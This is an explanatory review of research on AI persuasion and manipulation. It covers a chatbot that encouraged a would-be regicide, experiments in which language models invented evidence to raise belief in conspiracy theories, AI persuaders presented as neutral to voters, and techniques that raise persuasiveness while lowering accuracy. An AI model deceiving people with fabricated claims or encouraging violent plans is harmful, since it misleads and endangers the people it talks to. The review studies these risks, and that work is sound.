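Researchers disagree about how AI will affect violent extremism. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, warn that AI could expose many more people to propaganda and shorten the time between radicalisation and action. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, thinks AI will make propaganda and recruitment easier but will not transform terrorism quickly. An analysis published by GNET, a research network on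 extremism and technology, concludes that the effect of generative AI so far is hard to determine.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, a masked 19-year-old with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created with the app Replika. They had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

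The chatbot cannot have given Chail the idea for the killing, because he had it before he joined Replika. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

The chatbot, Sarai, encouraged him. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he later asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

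But the chatbot had also told Chail on 11 December that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. The chatbot may therefore have helped him reach the castle and later helped stop him.

Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the time of the offence, but that the psychosis began no earlier than September, after he had formed the plan. Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence agreed that he had been psychotic. The third, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought he was an isolated, naive and unhappy teenager who could still tell fantasy from reality, but that the chatbot's support might have strengthened his intentions. One of the other two thought Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts had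 made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement.

The case fits the assumption that psychologically healthy adults can resist manipulation, since Chail was ill, isolated or both, depending on which psychiatrist was right. But it is a single case, and it came to light because he was arrested. If healthy users have told a chatbot about violent plans and received the same encouragement, a court would hear about it only if they acted on those plans.

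## AI conversations about conspiracy theories and elections

Unlike court cases such as Chail's, experiments include people whom an AI fails to persuade, because researchers measure every participant's beliefs before and after the conversation. The experiments in this section test AI persuasion on elections and on conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people.

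### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists had often assumed that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs, and that evidence therefore does little to change their minds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested another explanation, that earlier corrections had failed because they did not address each believer's own reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI system summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

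The conversations reduced participants' belief in the conspiracy theories they discussed by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Even people with deeply entrenched beliefs were affected, and participants also became less confident in conspiracy theories they had not discussed. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

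The 20% is a fall in average confidence, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In a later replication, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Of the participants who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% finished on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

The journal Science has since warned readers about errors in the 2024 paper. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%. A separate team found a similar effect for theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

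*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original version | 10.9 |
| First | AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
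| First | Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI avoids facts and evidence | 3.8 |
| Second | Original version | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Unrelated topic (control) | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing facts and evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which did little to change people's minds. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences between versions, so friendliness or length may matter somewhat. Participants who knew the AI would try to persuade them changed their views nearly as much as the others, which suggests a warning is a weak defence, at least against good evidence.

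Deference to machines does not seem to explain the results either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, invented facts might work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants whose confidence in the theory was between 25 and 75 out of 100. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments they allowed it to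 invent evidence.

| AI system | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
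| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it, unless it had to be accurate. In the first two experiments, participants who talked with an AI promoting the theory found its arguments stronger than other participants found the arguments against it. They also rated the promoting AI as less adversarial and no more biased. One participant was unsure whether the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. After a conversation in which standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, their belief rose from 49 to 99.

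In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely, but participants also started at 55 on average, so they had slightly more room to move down than up.

Many people who became more confident in a conspiracy theory still would not repeat it in public, which is some evidence of resistance. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it from either Claude or Grok, that share rose by about 9 points, and neither rise was statistically distinguishable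 from zero.

### Corrections and safeguards

In a debrief afterwards, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second AI that had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The belief of the person worried about aircraft trails fell from 99 to 10.

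This supports quick recovery, but only under very favourable conditions. The correction came within minutes, from a source that knew exactly which lies the person had heard. Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't told that they have just talked to a liar. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not leave participants misled for two months to see whether they recovered on their own, so it is unknown how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

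OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which promoted the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, partly because GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory instead, and partly because its arguments for the theory were weaker when they had to be accurate. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when the researchers had told it to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

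Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 5.1 points under the accuracy instruction. An AI can mislead with true statements by leaving out context, and a fact-checker checking each statement separately will find little wrong.

### Openness works both ways

The two sets of experiments show both the benefit and the danger of responding to evidence. Believers who lower their confidence when they meet strong evidence are being reasonable. But they can't check during a conversation whether a statistic is real, so the same responsiveness lets a liar deceive them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, which suggests that the people who are easiest to correct are often the easiest to mislead.

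This makes resistance a doubtful goal in itself. Someone who ignores every argument from an AI is safe from its lies but also keeps any false belief it could have corrected. People need a way to tell good evidence from bad, and they got little help with that from these conversations.

The believers in the earlier experiments held their theories firmly, whereas the people AI talked into conspiracy theories were unsure to begin with. The results therefore show that AI can move undecided people towards a false belief, but not that it can persuade a firm sceptic.

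### Voters in three countries

Most voters have firmer views about presidential candidates than about a theory they are unsure of. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. The experiments took place before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and another concerned a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. In the American experiment, voters first explained which issue or personal quality mattered most to them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI over about eight minutes.

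| Experiment | Participants | Gap between opposing groups after the conversation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts, psychedelic drugs | 501 | 22.7 (people without strong views) |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI. They are differences between groups that heard opposite cases, so each group moved only about five points from where it started. News reports that chatbots shifted voters by ten points, such as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, can therefore make one conversation seem more persuasive than it was.

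Voting intentions also changed. In Canada, the share of people who would vote for Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after a conversation with the AI that supported him, and the equivalent rise for Poilievre was 7.2 points. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, one of the senior authors, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched.

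The differences between the experiments resemble those in ordinary campaigns, where voters who know little are easier to persuade. Americans had heard about Donald Trump for years, but probably few people in Massachusetts had heard much about psychedelic drug policy. Even strong opponents of the psychedelics proposal moved 14.8 points towards it, compared with opponents who talked to the AI about something else.

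As in the conspiracy experiments, the AI was less persuasive without facts. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the groups fell from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 points in Poland. Tailoring the conversation to the voter made no detectable difference in Poland.

### Comparison with advertising

The AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) puts this at roughly four times the effect of advertisements, but the ratio depends on which advertisements are used for comparison. The average advertisement in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments moved opinions by the equivalent of about 1.25 points out of 100, which would make the ratio about three. The pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters by a little over two points,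 so its advantage over advertisements was smaller.

The conversation also lasted much longer than a typical advertisement, and a campaign can't easily get its opponents to spend eight minutes with its chatbot. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that voters outside an experiment can ignore the AI and will also hear from the other side. The AI was more persuasive per participant than an advertisement, but that doesn't establish that it would win more votes for the same money.

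### Durability and accuracy

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered a second survey. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of each person's initial change in candidate preference remained, which would reduce the original gap of 2.9 points to about one point. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the remaining difference in candidate preference was not statistically significant, although the pro-Harris group was still about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her.

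The estimate of a third is more precise than the direct comparison but less reliable, because it follows the people whose answers changed, and some of them may have changed their answers just from spending time thinking about the election. By both estimates, the effect on voters faded faster than the effect on conspiracy believers, whom the AI had also moved further. Election news may be one reason, but voters who followed it closely did not clearly lose more of the effect.

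The AI's claims were mostly accurate, with some bad exceptions. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, scored the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100. The average was about 81 for the standard conversations in Canada and 79 in Poland. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump AI's claims scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris AI's. The pro-Harris AI also made mistakes, such as telling one voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped.

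The AI also made less accurate claims for the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland, even though the researchers had instructed it to stick to facts. The differences were only about 3 and 6 points. In both countries, the AI still moved voters about as far when it argued for the right-leaning candidate as when it argued for the rival.

### Who moved most

The conspiracy experiments provide the best evidence on individual differences.

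| Trait | Believers who heard the case against their theory | Unsure people who heard the case for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | People who trusted AI moved further | People who trusted AI moved further |
| Education | No reliable difference | Better-educated people moved slightly less |
| Strength of belief | No reliable difference | Everyone was unsure at the start |
| Political views | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
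| Age | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Trust in AI made people easier to persuade but was not essential. In *Just the Facts*, believers with low trust still moved 10.7 points more than the control group. Open-minded people also moved further, but the researchers measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so the conversation might have influenced their answers. Among unsure people, frequent users of AI were harder to move, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes.

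Trust in AI was the best predictor of how far voters' views shifted in Canada. In Poland, the best predictor was age, with older people shifting less. Americans shifted more when the AI argued against their preferred candidate than when it argued for that candidate, partly because committed supporters had little room to become more supportive. Trump supporters shifted more than Harris supporters, but the two groups received different arguments that also differed in accuracy, so this does not show that either party's voters are easier to persuade.

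None of these analyses included psychiatric history, loneliness or recent personal crises. The studies found little sign of a vulnerable minority when they looked at age and education, but they can't be used to compare people who have a mental illness with people who don't.

An unmeasured minority of vulnerable people is still unlikely to explain the whole increase in belief. In the first experiment with unsure people, those who heard the case for their theory started at about 55 out of 100 and rose by 13.6 points on average. If vulnerable people also started at 55, each could rise by at most 45 points. To account for the whole increase, they would have to make up at least 30% of the sample, and every one of them would have to become completely certain. About the same proportion of people have a mental disorder at some time in their lives, but it is far more likely that many people with no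 such history also became more convinced.

The same reasoning doesn't work for the American election, where the average shift was so small that a small minority could in principle account for all of it, as with advertising.

### Rational persuasion or manipulation

Someone who believes that healthy adults resist manipulation could object that none of these experiments count against that view, because answering a person's arguments with evidence is rational persuasion. The objection is right about the experiments that reduced conspiracy beliefs. They show how far a short conversation can move people, which is relevant to how strong the persuader is, but they are not evidence of manipulation.

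In the experiments where the AI promoted conspiracy theories with invented evidence, it deceived people and moved their beliefs about as far as it did when it argued against the theories. These people may have reasoned sensibly from false information that they had no means of checking in a five- or ten-minute conversation. But someone who reasons well from a fabricated statistic has still failed to resist manipulation, because they end up with a false belief that the manipulator wanted them to have.

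The election experiments fall somewhere between the two. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, and it gave reasons that voters could inspect. But Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed only afterwards that they had instructed it to support a candidate. A voter who thinks a source is neutral has no reason to discount its claims as she would those in a campaign advertisement. A press release from Nature Asia (2025) says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match the instructions in the American experiment.

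The false description may not have added much to the effect. Conspiracy believers changed their views nearly as much when they knew the AI was meant to change their minds, although it was giving them good evidence and the subject was different. No comparable group of American voters talked to an AI that openly supported a candidate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from that of its apparent neutrality.

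## AI compared with expert human persuaders

In the conspiracy and election experiments, researchers measured how much an AI changed people's views, but they did not test skilled humans on the same task. An eight-minute conversation with any attentive person might have changed those views as much. The comparison matters because most of the evidence that healthy adults resist persuasion comes from studies of human persuaders. If AI systems are no more persuasive than a good canvasser, people should resist them about as well as they resist canvassers.

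### Parity in the early studies

Until the middle of 2025, AI and human persuaders seemed about equally good. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies that compared the two directly and met its inclusion standards, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero and could easily be due to chance.

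The results behind this average varied widely, and chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation. Some participants had read short vaccination messages by GPT-3, an early model, while others had discussed politics with the much newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. But they had only twelve estimates, and three factors can fit so few quite well by chance.

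Seven of the twelve estimates came from single written messages, which give an AI no chance to answer objections. So the finding of parity applies mostly to older models, often tested in a format that later turned out to suit them badly.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

Much of the newer evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and its university partners. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) describes dozens of studies over two years with more than 80,000 participants. The programme covers more than persuasion. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) divides influence into the abilities to deceive people, persuade them and form relationships with them.

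*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions to measure how much each added to the persuasive effect.

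| Change to the AI | Effect without the change (pp) | Added by the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Training to pick the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same training, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
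| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or fraudster therefore doesn't need one of the largest models to have a persuasive one. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

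The figure for computing power is a prediction from a fitted curve. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the leading commercial models. The companies' training seemed to matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. OpenAI keeps its methods private, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

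The researchers also gave the models different instructions based on theories of persuasion. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out the listener's personal experiences, two techniques that human persuaders use, worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

Giving the models information about participants added less than one point to their persuasive effect in every version of the test, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting each person's weaknesses. This resembles Coppock's finding that the same argument moves different kinds of people by similar amounts. However, the models received only participants' opinions, their reasons for them, and details such as age, gender and party, which would not show whether someone had just lost a job or a parent.

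Personal details mattered much more in the university phishing trial, perhaps because someone who opens an email wonders whether the sender would really write to them, which isn't a concern for someone hearing an argument about housing policy.

### Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

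The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 6, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make up information, and this did not make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models pushed to produce many facts probably run out of good ones. This should not reassure listeners much, because the false claims did not make the AI less persuasive either.

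### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals, usually for about 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI, and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to use facts and evidence.

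The researchers recruited three groups of strong human persuaders to compare with the AI. They ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The top performers in each group won up to £1,000.

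| Human persuaders | Number of people | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points across the three experiments and 13.9 points in the first two. The AI therefore moved people more than one and a half times as far as the debaters did.

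No individual did better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points. They could have missed an exceptional persuader, because each debater held only about 18 conversations and the method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average. When they removed that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the about 16 that chance alone could produce.

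These AI systems are therefore superhuman at changing a stranger's opinion of a policy in a typed conversation, at least compared with the people in the experiment. Experienced negotiators or politicians might have done better. The professional canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, so skill at talking to people face to face may not carry over fully to typing.

The AI was also better at winning over people who had disagreed with the policy. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some people change their answer when asked a second time, but that would happen whoever they had talked to, so it can't explain the gap.

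### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for a rematch after about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, read the instructions it had received, and saw how much they had persuaded the other person in each of their earlier conversations. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

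The coaching made their messages 19% longer and increased the number of checkable claims by 54%, from about three per conversation to four and a half. But their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about the length of a debater's and made it wait about as long as a debater took to reply.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each reply | Points behind the full-speed AI |
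|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| AI slowed to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |

This table compares each group only with the full-speed AI in the same experiment, so the uncoached debaters are 6.0 points behind it instead of 4.6. The difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

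The AI therefore seems to have won by writing more, not by arguing better or understanding the other person more deeply. Judging by the average length and number of its messages, it wrote about 1,900 words per conversation at full speed, while a coached debater wrote about 280. The slowed AI tied with the debaters but still wrote slightly more than they did, about 350 words, because people exchanged more messages with it. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

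According to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), limits on how much an AI can write and how fast it can respond might reduce its advantage. But few people would choose a chatbot that took a minute and a half to give a 55-word answer, and the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, more than any of the human groups managed without coaching.

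### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more fact-checkable claims, whether true or false. The full-speed AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation (claim density) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for claim density, human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

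Each extra claim adds less than the one before. The effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The gap between the slowed AI and the full-speed AI implies that this amount is

4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

On this rough estimate, an AI that made 74 claims instead of 37 would gain another 2.6 points, if anybody read them all.

Claim density can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters tied with the slowed AI while making fewer than half as many claims, so they must have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their claims better or made up for having fewer with other skills. The evidence linking claim density to persuasion is also mostly correlational. Limiting the AI's messages reduced the number of claims it made, but also changed everything else that depends on length and speed.

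However, participants' ratings of their partners fit the explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human, but this did not make it more persuasive.

It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should, or a long list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging the arguments themselves. The first two explanations are compatible with good reasoning, but the third is a mental shortcut that a manipulator could exploit by padding a weak case. The experiments don't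 distinguish between these explanations.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive. Mistakes by the automatic fact-checker would have made any real relationship look weaker, but probably wouldn't have hidden a strong one.

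This is a serious problem for the theory of epistemic vigilance, at least in conversations like these. Few people know enough about a topic such as rail subsidies to recognise a false statistic, and the participants knew nothing about their partner, not even whether it was human. They also received nearly 300 words at once, which left little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

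### How many people moved, and which

As in the conspiracy experiments, the average shift of 13.9 points was too large to come from a very small vulnerable minority. Even if only vulnerable people changed their views, and each went from complete disagreement to complete agreement, they would have to make up 14% of participants to produce that average. The actual shifts were surely smaller and spread across more people.

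The researchers also checked whether the AI's advantage over human persuaders held across 49 overlapping groups of participants, defined by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

The 45 significant results show that the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders for nearly every group, but they don't show that every group resisted it equally well. In an invented example, an AI moves younger people by 20 points and human persuaders move them by 14, while the figures for older people are 8 and 2. The AI leads by 6 points in both groups, yet the younger people are far easier to persuade.

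Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly affected the size of the AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement with the policy and 3.7 points among those who began with high agreement, partly because the second group had less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge gave only a little protection against the AI's extra persuasive power.

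In the earlier experiments with 19 models, the average AI moved people who initially disagreed with its position by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Initial disagreement clearly did not protect people, but the larger shift doesn't show that opponents were more gullible, because they had more room to move.

### Paid volunteers, strangers and text

The participants volunteered and earned about £12 an hour. They could leave after two exchanges, but most stayed for about six. Outside an experiment, many would have ignored the AI's first message. People who never join online studies, probably including many in a severe crisis, might also respond differently.

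The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead might not extend to persuaders people already know. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that an AI would have to earn. The experiment's rules also held the humans back somewhat. To keep them from using AI, the rules barred them from pasting in prepared answers or starting to type while they waited for a reply, which made them slower than they might be in ordinary messaging.

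Nobody has run the same contest by voice or face to face. An AI can't speak 300 words in under a second, and a human persuader in the room can use her tone and expression. Earlier studies suggest that tone and expression may help only modestly, since political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. But those studies tested recorded messages, not a persuader who can watch the listener's face and respond.

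Some critics think such limits leave the main question open. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beats experts at narrow tasks in contrived settings, but places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional when every kind of influence is counted, including building relationships and capturing attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not carried over outside the lab. Both may be right without contradicting the experiments, since an AI that is superhuman in typed debates could still be unremarkable at getting people to start them.

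### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to do something that takes more effort than changing their opinion on a survey scale. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they completed every step.

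The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where the AI got roughly one extra signature for every five people it talked to. Faisal reports a rise from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second experiment.

Most of the effect on signatures was among people who already supported the cause and acted on that view without changing their minds. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition. The extra signatures are therefore weak evidence that healthy adults can be talked out of their views. Still, the researchers had told the AI to hide its attempt to persuade, so participants had less reason to be on their guard.

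Information about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. In the second experiment, it raised signing by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. Leading people from small commitments to larger ones, as cults do with newcomers, raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the techniques raised it most, by 23.7 points. Every strategy increased signing, and the gap between the best and the worst was fairly small.

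Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it obtained, and they warn that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is imprecise. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, so its estimated correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

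The last of the experiments with expert persuaders found a similar result for charitable donations. In it, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus, and the participant could donate any part of it.

Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI made more people donate, and those who donated also gave more. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more reliable. However, as Linch points out, people may treat a fraction of a pound very differently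 from a donation they would notice in their bank account. The participants had also only just received the pound.

The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, which is rational persuasion if the facts are right. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings don't show which technique worked, because people may think well of whoever has just persuaded them.

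### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants from all four experiments with expert persuaders. In the three that had measured opinions, 2,782 people answered, about two-thirds of the original number. Half of them had held their conversations at least ten months earlier.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5–10 months later (pp) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
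|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The charity conversations also had no detectable effect when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. In the earlier experiments with 19 models, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

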